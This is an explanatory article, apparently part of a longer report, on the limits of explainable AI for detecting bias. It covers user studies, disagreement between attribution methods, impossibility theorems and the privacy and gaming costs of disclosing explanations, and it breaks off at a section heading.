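Explanations can help people find the source of a bias, but they cannot establish on their own whether a model is biased. A model can discriminate without using the column that records sex or race. Most fairness measures also compare results between groups, which an explanation of one decision does not show. In experiments, explanations changed how fair people thought a model was but did not reliably help them correct its unfair decisions. Explanations can also be less faithful to the model for some groups than for others.

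Many researchers have hoped that explanations would expose bias. If an explanation shows a loan officer that a woman's sex lowered her score, the officer can object. The refusal alone would give no clue that anything was wrong. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) notes that people have long seen explanations based on a model's inputs as central tools for auditing fairness. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, examined 175 articles that claim a link between explanations and fairness. One of them described explainability as the capacity to "reach and guarantee fairness".

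### A model can discriminate without using sex

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 people in each group have incomes high enough for approval. The model also deducts points from anyone who went to a women's college, as 40 of the women did. Twenty-four of those 40 have high enough incomes, but the deduction leaves only nine of them above the approval threshold. The lender therefore approves 60 men and 45 women.

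Popular feature-attribution methods would give sex a value of zero for all of these applicants, because the model does not use it. A rejected woman might learn that her college lowered her score by ten points, but she would have little reason to suspect sex discrimination unless she knew that the model treats other women's colleges the same way.

A large attribution for sex or race does not prove unfairness either. Deck and colleagues discuss using standardised tests to predict success at college. Students who can afford coaching and a second attempt tend to score higher, so the same score may mean different things in different groups. A model that uses group membership can allow for this and predict better for the disadvantaged group. Attributions cannot settle whether it should do so, because that is a moral and legal question.

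### One decision cannot reveal an error rate

Suppose a lender refuses anyone with more than two missed payments. A rejected applicant with three receives a counterfactual explanation saying that she would have been accepted with two, which is true wherever she lives.

In one town, among applicants who would repay, 10% of women and 10% of men have more than two missed payments. In another town, the figures are 30% for women and 10% for men, perhaps because more women there have irregular earnings. The model and the explanation are the same in both towns, but in the second the lender wrongly refuses women three times as often as men.

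To discover this, the lender must look at many applicants and find out, as far as possible, who would have repaid. It does not need explanations for that. Deck and colleagues make the same point about group fairness measures in general, which people can check from a model's outputs alone.

Deck and colleagues sorted the claims in the 175 articles into seven types. Some authors claimed that explanations promote fairness in general, while others claimed that explanations help people measure unfairness, trace its sources, reduce it, judge whether a system is fair, see the system as fairer, or apply their own idea of fairness to it. Deck and colleagues found that many of these claims were vague, lacked a moral justification for the kind of fairness involved, or overstated what the methods can do. For example, several articles treated any use of a sensitive attribute as unfair without explaining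 why.

This criticism addresses researchers' claims and does not measure how often explanations fail in practice. Deck and colleagues want researchers to specify the explanation method, the kind of fairness, how the method is supposed to produce that fairness, and who benefits. *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness*, a follow-up by Deck, Schomäcker and Speith (2024), does part of this. It distinguishes eight fairness aims and discusses how explanations could help with each at different stages of a system's life.

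### Professors and teachers

Even if explanations cannot measure bias, they might help the person making the final decision notice a model's unfair mistakes. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested this with 600 members of the public in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Each participant read 14 short biographies and decided whether each one described a professor or a teacher. Participants saw a model's recommendations and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The model was wrong about six of the 14, always in line with gender stereotypes. It labelled three women who were professors as teachers, and three men who were teachers as professors.

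One group of participants saw no explanations. The second saw the biographies with job-relevant words highlighted, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The third saw them with gender-associated words highlighted, such as "husband" and "wife". The highlighted words came from two real models that used different vocabularies but gave identical recommendations on these biographies.

Participants who saw gendered words highlighted rated the model's fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 among those who saw job-related words. The recommendations were the same, so the difference came from the explanations alone. Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings rejected 52% of the recommendations, while those who gave the highest rejected 31%. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary, that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to reject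 a recommendation when the highlighted words were gendered.

However, they did not get better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers but only 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 points. Explanations showing gendered words cut the gap to 9.7 points, because participants made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. Explanations showing job-related words widened it. The improvement depended on the kind of mistakes the model made. If its recommendations had all been correct, the same distrust of stereotypes would have introduced new errors.

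### Loans and women's colleges

The women's-college example resembles an experiment by Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model deliberately biased against women. The model used the applicant's sex for some participants and the applicant's college, which was sometimes a women's college, for others. Each person judged ten applicants, and the model favoured three of the five men and two of the five women.

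Some participants saw a chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction. Everyone then learned that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% that US guidance uses as a warning sign. Some participants whose model used colleges as an input also learned which colleges were mostly for women. Participants then judged ten more applicants. The table shows the main effects of explanations, and of adding this information for people who already had them. For the model that used colleges, the last row covers people who were told about both the approval gap and the women's colleges.

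| What changed | Source of bias | Rating of the model's fairness | Approval rate for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations added | sex | −0.89 | −13 points |
| Explanations added | college | no significant change | −7 points |
| Information about bias added | sex | no significant change | +8 points |
| Information about bias added | college | −0.66 | +10 points |

Explanations helped people see that a model was unfair when it used applicants' sex directly, but not when it used their colleges. In both cases, the explanations led people to approve fewer women, while approvals of men did not change significantly. Some participants adopted the model's bias about colleges, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

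Telling people about the bias helped those who had explanations to approve more women, but mostly by undoing the harm the explanations had caused. People given both explanations and information about the bias recognised it better than people given neither, but their decisions were not significantly fairer. A few participants still trusted the model, and one reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

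Explanations also appeared to make decisions more accurate, but this result means little because Goyal and colleagues had built their data so that women were more often late with payments. Anyone who followed the model's bias was therefore more likely to be "right". In every condition, people working with the model still made fairer decisions than the model alone.

Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Xinru Wang, Chen Liang and Ming Yin on bidding for rental housing. Explanations of a biased model led participants to make less fair decisions, even after the researchers removed the model and its explanations.

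### Showing people the bias itself

The explanations in these experiments showed why a model made a single prediction. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, instead showed people a chart of the model's overall bias between ethnic groups, with a bar for each input's contribution. This gives a decision-maker information about groups that an ordinary feature attribution lacks.

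Daish and colleagues had 48 people decide whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles came from the COMPAS data, adjusted so that reoffending was equally common in every group. Each participant decided alone, with advice, and with advice plus the chart. The advice was right half the time, and the researchers generated the charts at random instead of measuring a real model. For each participant, they calculated the absolute difference in accuracy between Black and white candidates and between men and women.

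| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap by race | Average gap by sex | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 27 points |
| With advice | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19 points |
| With advice and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. But participants made four times as many decisions with the chart as they did alone, and small samples can produce large gaps by chance. The last column shows the average gap for someone who is right 60% of the time about every group, which is close to the participants' accuracy in all three conditions. This person is unbiased, but their average gap still shrinks about as much as the gap in the experiment. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal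 numbers of decisions, but this calculation suggests that the effect is large. A fair test would have participants make the same number of decisions in each condition.

People's views of how fair a system is can also change for reasons unrelated to its fairness. Deck and colleagues cite research in which people tended to regard unfavourable decisions as unfair whatever explanation they received. In another study, explanations increased people's trust and their sense of fairness even when the scenario suggested that the system was unfair. Deck and colleagues therefore propose a different goal, which is for people to see a system as fair only when it is. This goal is especially important because explanations can be made to look unbiased when the model is biased.

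### Explanations that are less faithful for some groups

A surrogate that agrees with a black box 90% of the time may be much less faithful for a small group. Suppose it agrees in 828 of 900 majority cases and 72 of 100 minority cases. Overall agreement is 90%, but the explanation is wrong about the black box for 8% of the majority and 28% of the minority. As with the sparse models in the previous section, the cause can be that a simple model gains little overall by getting a rare group right.

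In 2022, two groups of researchers, one led by Aparna Balagopalan and the other by Jessica Dai, argued that unequal explanation quality is itself a form of unfairness. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) note that later work found unequal explanation quality even when the model's predictions were fair, and that a 2025 study found gender differences in feature attributions for language models.

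Explanations can also differ in how much they help people change a decision. A model might reject men and women at the same rate, but rejected men might typically need to reduce their debts by 3,000 to be approved, and rejected women by 6,000. Comparing rejection rates would miss this difference.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* tries to bring these concerns under one definition. Let E be the explanation a person receives and R the features that are relevant to the task. Explanations are fair between groups *a* and *b* if, for every value *r*,

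P(E | R = *r*, group *a*) = P(E | R = *r*, group *b*).

People who are alike in every relevant way should get the same kinds of explanation. Suppose a model approves two applicants with the same income and debts. Income adds nine points to the first applicant's score and six to the second's, while debts subtract two points from the first and four from the second. The model has treated them differently although the outcome is the same, and checking only approval rates would not reveal this.

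Whether a model passes depends heavily on which features count as relevant. In the women's-college example, the lender's model passes if college counts as relevant, because a man and a woman with the same income and college would get the same explanation, and fails if it doesn't. The definition shows what people need to argue about, but someone still has to decide whether college is a legitimate reason for the lender's decision.

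The survey also argues that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model reasons fairly. Data on past decisions cannot show, without further assumptions, whether the model would have treated someone the same way had they belonged to another group, because that is a question about causes. One of the survey's five requirements is that all groups should be equally able to understand explanations and act on them, but no existing measure covers it.

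### Who gets an interpretable decision

A hybrid interpretable model uses simple rules for some people and a black box for everyone else. Jabbar Zare and colleagues give an example trained on the COMPAS data. It has three rules:

- no prior crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend;
- more than five prior crimes and aged 24 to 30: will reoffend;
- one to three prior crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend.

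A random forest decides all the remaining cases. The readable part of this model can therefore decide cases for most people over 30 with short records, but never for a 22-year-old defendant.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this inequality by the share of each group that the rules cover. The coverage disparity is the highest share minus the lowest. If the highest share is 65%, for white defendants, and the lowest is 40%, for Black defendants, the disparity is 25 percentage points.

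They tested four methods of building hybrid models on COMPAS, the Adult income data and a larger set of US employment records, and compared coverage by age, sex and race. For each method and dataset, they trained about 10,000 models on random resamples and kept the most accurate ones at each level of coverage. Coverage often differed between groups, in some cases by nearly 100 percentage points, so that the rules covered nearly all of one group and almost none of another. On COMPAS, the rules from one method generally covered a smaller share of Black defendants than of the other racial groups.

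The disparities tended to be largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. Arbitrariness also tended to be greatest in that range. Some people received a rule-based decision from about half of the equally accurate models and a black-box decision from the rest, so whether they got a readable reason depended on which model the developer happened to choose.

To reduce the disparity, Jabbar Zare and colleagues changed two of the methods to reject any set of rules with a disparity above five points in the training data. On new data, the disparities fell substantially, with little change in accuracy or the number of rules. The limit often narrowed gaps in selection rates and true-positive rates as well, but it did little to reduce arbitrariness.

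A higher share of rule-based decisions is not always an advantage. The measure does not account for what the rules predict, so a group could have high coverage because a harsh or inaccurate rule applies to most of its members. Knowing the reason for a bad decision would help them challenge it but would not make it fair.

### What explanations add to a bias audit

Explanations become more useful once an auditor has measured a gap between groups and wants to know where it comes from. Daish and colleagues describe a method for this, although they did not use it to produce the charts in their experiment. The auditor shuffles one column of the data, so that each person gets someone else's value, and measures the gap again. After several repetitions,

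contribution of an input = original gap − average gap after shuffling that input.

In the women's-college example, approval rates for men and women differ by 15 points. Shuffling the college column spreads the deduction evenly over men and women, so the gap falls to about zero, which means the college column contributes about 15 points. Shuffling incomes leaves the gap almost unchanged, because men and women in this example have similar incomes. The auditor now knows to look at colleges, even though sex was never an input to the model.

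This requires data on each applicant's sex, which a lender may not have. Shuffling also creates unrealistic cases, such as men who attended women's colleges, and it can understate an input's role if another input contains much the same information. A large contribution doesn't show that an input is illegitimate, since missed payments might account for much of a gap and still be a good reason to refuse a loan.

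Someone who knows the subject then has to interpret the explanation. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, some participants noticed that the model gave surprising weight to an applicant's college but did not connect this with the applicant's sex. One suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but could not tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating. An auditor could settle the question in minutes by looking up whom the college admits.

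Removing the suspect input may not be the right remedy. Deck and colleagues point out that the language of hate speech differs with the group it targets, so a detector that cannot use those differences may work better for the majority than for everyone else. After any change, the auditor has to measure each group's error rates again.

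## Why can no single explanation serve every purpose?

The qualities people want from an explanation conflict, and different people need explanations for different tasks. A short explanation leaves out part of what the model does, while a detailed one may be useless to someone who wants to know what to change. Common methods also give conflicting accounts of the same decision, often because they are designed to answer different questions. Explaining more may also expose personal data or trade secrets, or help people cheat the system.

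### Qualities that conflict

Shorter explanations are often less faithful to the model. In a hypothetical example, a lender trains surrogate decision trees of several sizes and compares each tree's predictions with those of its black-box model on 1,000 new applicants.

| Leaves in the tree | Agreement with the black box | Applicants it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 220 |
| 4 | 85% | 150 |
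| 16 | 93% | 70 |
| 64 | 97% | 30 |
| 256 | 99% | 10 |

A loan officer could memorize the four-leaf tree, but it gets the black box's decision wrong for 150 people, so it cannot give the true reasons for those decisions. The largest tree is wrong for only ten people, but few officers could understand it. Simplicity and accuracy conflict here because the black box distinguishes between applicants in more ways than a small tree can represent.

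A lender can keep an explanation both short and faithful by describing only part of what the model does. "We refuse people with your income who have more than two missed payments" may be exactly right for one applicant and a few others like her, but it leaves out how the model treats everyone else.

Faithfulness conflicts with plausibility when a model relies on something people do not expect. For example, a model that detects disease in X-rays might rely on a hospital's watermark. A faithful explanation would highlight the watermark and look absurd, while an unfaithful one that highlighted the lungs would look convincing. This makes it hard to judge explanations by comparing them with experts' reasons. *Position* (2026) describes a test on chest X-rays in which seven highlighting methods all did significantly worse than radiologists. The methods may have been unfaithful, or they may have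 shown correctly that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image.

An explanation is stable if it changes little when the case changes slightly or someone reruns the method. Some instability is only noise. SHAP, a popular feature-attribution method, often relies on random sampling, so two runs can produce different lists of important inputs. More computing time reduces this noise.

Other instability is unavoidable if the explanation is to give good advice. Suppose a lender approves only loans that run for less than 12 months or more than 36. Someone who asks for 23 months should shorten the loan, and someone who asks for 25 should lengthen it. A method whose advice changes only gradually would have to recommend "no change" somewhere in between, which is wrong because the lender rejects all loans in that range. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and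 colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Hidde Fokkema and colleagues that attribution methods that change gradually in this way can fail near such turning points.

### What four people need from one refused loan

The applicant in the earlier example had a 22% risk of default, 12 points above average. Missed payments added nine points, a short employment record added five, and a good income subtracted two. Suppose the lender refuses anyone above 20% and would have approved her if she had 4,000 less debt.

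| Person | Question | Explanation that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Is the model working as intended? | The effect of every input, across many applicants |
| Loan officer | Should I rely on this score? | The main reasons for it, and how often such scores are wrong |
| Auditor | Does the lender treat groups fairly? | Error rates by group, and records of how the lender built the model |
| Applicant | Is the refusal correct, and what can I do? | The facts the lender used, and a realistic change that would lead to approval |

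The attribution suits the officer fairly well. If he knows that the applicant's employment record is short because she has just finished medical training, he can discount those five points. The attribution is much less useful to the applicant. She cannot undo missed payments. Reducing her debt would get her the loan, but debt does not appear in the attribution because hers adds as much risk as the average applicant's.

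The counterfactual about debt gives the applicant a target, but it would not help a developer discover that the model treats a blank employment date as zero months of work. An auditor could collect thousands of counterfactuals and still not know the model's error rates, for the reasons given in the previous section. The developer's charts contain the information the applicant needs, but she would need training to find it.

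*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) found similar differences in more than 100 publications. Developers want to check and improve a system. Users such as loan officers want to know when to trust it, affected people want fair treatment, and regulators want to know who is accountable for mistakes. The paper adds deployers, who decide to bring a system into use and want people to accept it. A bank that wants customers to accept refusals has a reason to prefer convincing explanations, but a customer needs an explanation that would expose a mistake. Most of the publications claimed that explanations help with these aims but did not test this.

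People's needs also change with the task. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. All but two had worked in more than one role, and their needs depended more on their current responsibilities than on any fixed group they belonged to. They wanted to know how a system fails as much as how it works. All 18 had postgraduate degrees, so the interviews are weak evidence of what a typical loan applicant needs.

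An applicant may also want a justification, which technical methods do not supply. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that these methods describe how a model reached its output. These methods can show that missed payments added nine points, but the people who chose the data and built the model must answer whether missed payments should count that much.

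In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, or their picture of how something works. The fit depends on who the person is, what they want to do and how much is at stake. This definition accounts for the differences among the four people, but it risks favouring explanations that match mistaken beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, a credit officer believes that income is the only reason for a refusal. He gets a list of 20 important inputs, cannot make sense of it and ignores a model that would have improved his decisions. A shorter explanation that mentioned only income would fit his beliefs better, but it would be wrong.

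Martens and colleagues list seven separate flaws in explanations, which can be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, revealing, unnecessary or cherry-picked. Even a true explanation can be cherry-picked. For example, a bank might tell a woman that she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan, but hide the fact that the model would have approved her if she were a man. The paper draws on its authors' experience and on invented examples, and it calls for research on how often each flaw occurs.

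One response is to give each person a different explanation. Hoffman and colleagues describe an IBM demonstration with separate views for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends counterfactuals for people who use decisions or are subject to them, and feature attribution for developers and auditors. This suits each explanation to its audience, but every version still has to be faithful to the same model.

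### Methods that disagree about the same decision

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on one decision and get conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

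The interviewees cared most about which inputs ranked highest, so Krishna and colleagues measured how much two explanations agree on those inputs. Feature agreement is the share of top inputs that the two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only those in the same position. If one method lists missed payments, income and debt, and another lists missed payments, debt and age, feature agreement is two thirds and rank agreement is one third.

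One study compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked inputs in orders that tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked regions or single pixels. Two methods that ranked regions had a correlation of 0.90, while two others that ranked pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

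Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. Participants often chose a method because it had better theory or was newer (33%), because its explanation matched their intuition (32%), or because people normally use it for tabular data (23%). Fourteen said they encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two used a measure such as faithfulness. These numbers are small, but choosing by intuition is worrying because it favours plausible explanations, and a surprising explanation may be the one that reveals an error.

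Many disagreements between methods arise because they measure different things. SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction, while a gradient measures how the prediction responds to a slight change in an input. SHAP gives the refused applicant's debt a value of zero, while the gradient shows that less debt would help, and both are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore proposes checks to make before concluding that two methods conflict. They should explain the same output in terms of the same inputs, use the same comparison cases and treat missing inputs alike. Each should also have run long enough to give a precise answer.

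*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanation methods to differences in how they handle inputs that depend on one another and inputs that act in combination. It then looks for groups of cases in which the methods agree. However, *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which tested ways of explaining flood detection from radar images, warns that methods can agree and all be wrong, and that a single method can give different explanations when its settings change.

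*XALIGN* (2026) views disagreement between explanations more positively, as a source of insight into the model. This is reasonable for a developer who has time to investigate, but a loan officer with an applicant waiting still has to choose between two conflicting charts.

### What feature attributions cannot show

The refused applicant's debt had an attribution of zero, although reducing it would have changed the decision. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such failures are a general problem for attribution methods with two properties:

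- The shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one, as nine, five and minus two add up to 12.
- If a model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's share is what it would be if that input were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's responses along a path from a reference case to the actual one.

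An invented example shows how the proof works. Three models estimate an applicant's chance of approval from income alone, and the applicant earns 40,000.

| Model | Chance at 39,000 | Chance at 40,000 | Chance at 41,000 | Average chance among past applicants | Income's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 50% | 51% | 40% | +10 |
| B | 51% | 50% | 49% | 40% | +10 |
| C | 49% | 50% | 51% | 60% | −10 |

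With income as the only input, the two properties require its share to equal the applicant's chance minus the average chance. Income has the same share in models A and B, although earning slightly more raises the applicant's chance under A and lowers it under B. Models A and C respond identically to a small raise, but income has opposite shares in them. We can build such models by fixing the chances for incomes near 40,000 and changing the chances for other incomes until the average is what we want. Someone who sees only income's share therefore cannot tell whether a raise would help.

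The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around the applicant's value and that some comparison cases lie outside the range the applicant is asking about. The second is that the family of models is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and differently elsewhere, as a moderately large neural network is. Under these conditions, no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether an input matters nearby or which way to change it. The result does not apply to linear models because they respond to a change in the same way everywhere.

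The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show whether attributions mislead people about the models developers actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Methods that examine only small changes near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but also failed in many tests. On images, every method performed about as well as random guessing.

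For a specific question, the lender can simply change the applicant's details and run the model again. Suppose the model's output can change at most L times as fast as the input. If the lender tries *n* random values within a distance δ, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, five tries are enough for a 92% chance. The number of tries needed rises steeply when several inputs change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten inputs would take about 20,000. This approach also requires the lender to know what it wants to find out. The lender can still use SHAP to show how a prediction differs from the average, which is a legitimate question, but most refused applicants are asking a different one.

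Inputs are also hard to rank by importance when they carry the same information. Suppose income and monthly bank deposits nearly always rise and fall together. One model may rely on income and another on deposits, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and deposits first for the other, so it may change whenever the lender retrains. Ranking the two as equal is stable but hides which of them the current model uses. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking in such cases can be faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. The paper restores stability by averaging over many models, but this no longer ranks related inputs against each other. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attribution to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, and proposes attributing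 predictions to groups of inputs instead. The lender could then report the combined contribution of income and deposits.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared explanations from pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the models differed on at least one of their top three inputs, and in 8.0% they had none in common. The first figure includes pairs that shared two of the three, but even one difference can matter. If sex is among the top three inputs for one model but not the other, an auditor who checks only the top three would flag the first model and pass the second.

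### Do people understand interpretable models better?

An interpretable model avoids disagreements between explanation methods, but people still have to understand the model. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do. The 168 participants who worked in schools used models that predict which Portuguese pupils will fail their final year, and the 168 who worked in property used models that predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

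Each participant worked with one black box and one interpretable model. The black box was a random forest, shown with or without a SHAP chart. The interpretable model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear model, shown as a formula. Participants tried to predict the model's output for one pupil or house and to name the input that mattered most to the model overall. They also rated how well they understood the system.

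Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models as groups on either task, but the specific type of model did matter. School staff predicted the output best with the black box that had no SHAP chart, while property workers did best with the one that had it. Participants were worst at naming the most important input when they used decision trees, because many picked the question at the top of the tree or one at the end of a branch. They also found the interpretable models more confusing. Bell and colleagues think extra information overloaded some people, since confused participants generally predicted the output less well, except with the black box without a chart.

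These results show that displaying a model's workings does not guarantee that people understand them. They are weaker evidence that black boxes are as explainable as models whose workings are visible. Everyone received an overview listing how important each input was to the model, so people with a black box could find the answer to the second task there. Predicting one output may also take little more than common sense, for example when a pupil has already failed several classes. Neither task tested whether people could find errors in the model, although finding them is a main reason for wanting to see how it works.

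Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the second task confused some participants, who looked for the most important input for that particular pupil or house. They also note that nothing was at stake for the participants. A lender could apply this study by testing its explanations on the people who will use them and training staff to read a tree or a formula. An auditor with time and training may still get much more from an interpretable model than these participants did in about ten minutes.

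### What disclosure can cost

An explanation can reveal private information about people in the training data. Some methods explain a loan refusal by showing a similar person whom the lender approved. If that person is a real customer, described by age, postcode and income, a neighbour who knows their age and postcode can learn their income. Martens and colleagues call this an explanation linkage attack. Repeated explanations can also help an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

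The lender can reduce the risk by describing the example broadly enough to fit several customers, for instance as someone aged 35 to 45 who earned 40,000 to 60,000. This protects each of them but makes the explanation less precise. A refused applicant who raises her income to 40,000 may find that she needed 52,000.

Explanations can also reveal trade secrets. A counterfactual such as "we would have approved you with an income above $3,000" reveals one of the lender's thresholds, and enough counterfactuals can reveal the whole model. If a lender uses a linear rule with ten numerical inputs, ten suitable counterfactuals that lie exactly on the boundary between approval and refusal are enough to calculate that boundary. Rebuilding a complicated black box takes many more counterfactuals. The lender can limit this risk by giving auditors full access in confidence and telling each applicant only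 what concerns her own case.

People can also use an explanation to change their inputs without changing what those inputs are meant to indicate. An applicant who learns that she has 4,000 too much debt might pay it off from her savings, which may make her a safer borrower. She might instead borrow the money from a relative until the lender has checked her file, and the model would give her the same improved score.

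If many people do this, the input becomes less useful for everyone. Suppose 800 applicants have low recorded debt and 10% of them default, while 200 have high recorded debt and 30% of them default. If half of the second group hide their debt, the low-debt group grows to 900 people and its default rate rises to about 12%. The lender may then charge honest borrowers more or refuse some of them.

Explanations are riskiest when the people receiving them are trying to avoid detection. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a card company explains that it flagged a payment because the amount was exactly $500 or because the payment came from abroad within hours of a purchase at home. Fraudsters can then avoid round amounts and space out their transfers. Langer and colleagues raise a similar concern about recruitment, where explaining a low score on a selection test might let candidates game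 the test and make it worthless.

Secrecy protects such a test, but it also prevents honest candidates from finding mistakes in their results. Using inputs that are hard to fake reduces this conflict. A lender that uses several years of repayment history can explain its decisions more openly than one that relies on a debt balance from a single day, because applicants can most easily improve a long repayment record by repaying their debts.

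## What is missed when explanations are sought mainly for bias and ethics?

People who study explanations mainly for signs of bias can miss faults that harm every group, such as a wrong calculation or a model's reliance on an irrelevant detail. They can also miss useful discoveries. Some researchers claim that concern with bias and ethics has crowded out other reasons to explain a system. Research reviews up to 2023 and older policy documents give this claim some support. But in the organisations researchers have studied, explanations mostly helped engineers find faults and rarely reached the people affected by the decisions.

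### Explaining a model to justify it or to question it

Przemyslaw Biecek and Wojciech Samek make the claim most directly in *Position*, which divides research on explanations into two cultures. They call one BLUE, from letters in "responsible models, legal issues, trust and ethics", and the other RED, for "research, explore and debug". The colours also come from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it to find its weaknesses.

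| | BLUE | RED |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Customers, patients and other lay users | Developers and researchers |
| Usual time of use | When the model makes decisions | While developers train the model |
| Qualities wanted | Simple and easy to understand | Faithful to the model and data, and useful for changing them |

In the earlier example of the refused loan, the applicant wants a BLUE explanation and the developer a RED one.

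Biecek and Samek's examples of RED work include a 2016 experiment by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin. They deliberately trained an image classifier on photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not, and showed its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be relying on. After seeing which parts of the images had influenced the predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. A comparison between groups of people could not have revealed the model's reliance on snow.

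Explanations can also help researchers learn something new from a model that works well, even when there is no decision to justify. In 2023, Felix Wong and colleagues trained neural networks on laboratory tests of 39,312 chemical compounds and used them to predict which of about 12 million others would kill bacteria. They identified the parts of each promising molecule that accounted for its high score. This led them to a new structural class of antibiotics, which they confirmed in the laboratory and in mice.

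Biecek and Samek argue that such work gets too little attention. They suggest that peer review is partly to blame, because reviewers often expect researchers to test a new method with a wide range of users, which makes it harder to publish a complicated method meant only for specialists. This is plausible, but they give no figures on how many papers it affects.

### What research reviews can show

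Biecek and Samek's main evidence is their reading of 11 highly cited review papers, nearly all from 2023, which they found through Google Scholar. Six focus on topics such as trust, fairness, users' rights and readers without technical training. Three are about how to evaluate explanations, and at least one covers debugging as well as trust. Only two focus on finding faults in models.

This is a weak measure of what researchers work on. Biecek and Samek do not report their search terms, how many reviews they found or how they classified them, so nobody can repeat the exercise. Reviews also tend to describe researchers' stated aims, which may have little to do with their methods. Biecek and Samek themselves quote the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who complains that papers on interpretability invoke trust or fairness and then present work that is hard to connect with either. A paper that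 gives trust as its aim and presents a new feature-attribution method looks BLUE in a review, although developers may use the method for debugging.

The reading also cannot show that ethics crowded out research on debugging, since a topic can be rare simply because few people have taken it up. Showing this would require evidence that debugging research shrank, or grew more slowly than it otherwise would have, because researchers turned to ethics.

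Evidence from 2025 adds little support. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) repeats Biecek and Samek's claim that RED work is relatively untapped, but offers no new count. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) quotes the aims of many papers, which mostly concern making a system's results understandable to people. That may serve ethics, but it may equally help a doctor notice a wrong diagnosis.

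Reviews of this kind can also overlook a large body of recent work on how language models operate internally, such as the OpenAI study of small circuits described earlier. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) is another example. It traced how one of the company's models chose a rhyming word before writing the line that led up to it. Both studies are attempts to explore and debug models, so the crowding-out claim fits the reviews of 2023 better than it fits explanation research as a whole today.

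### Does the system work at all?

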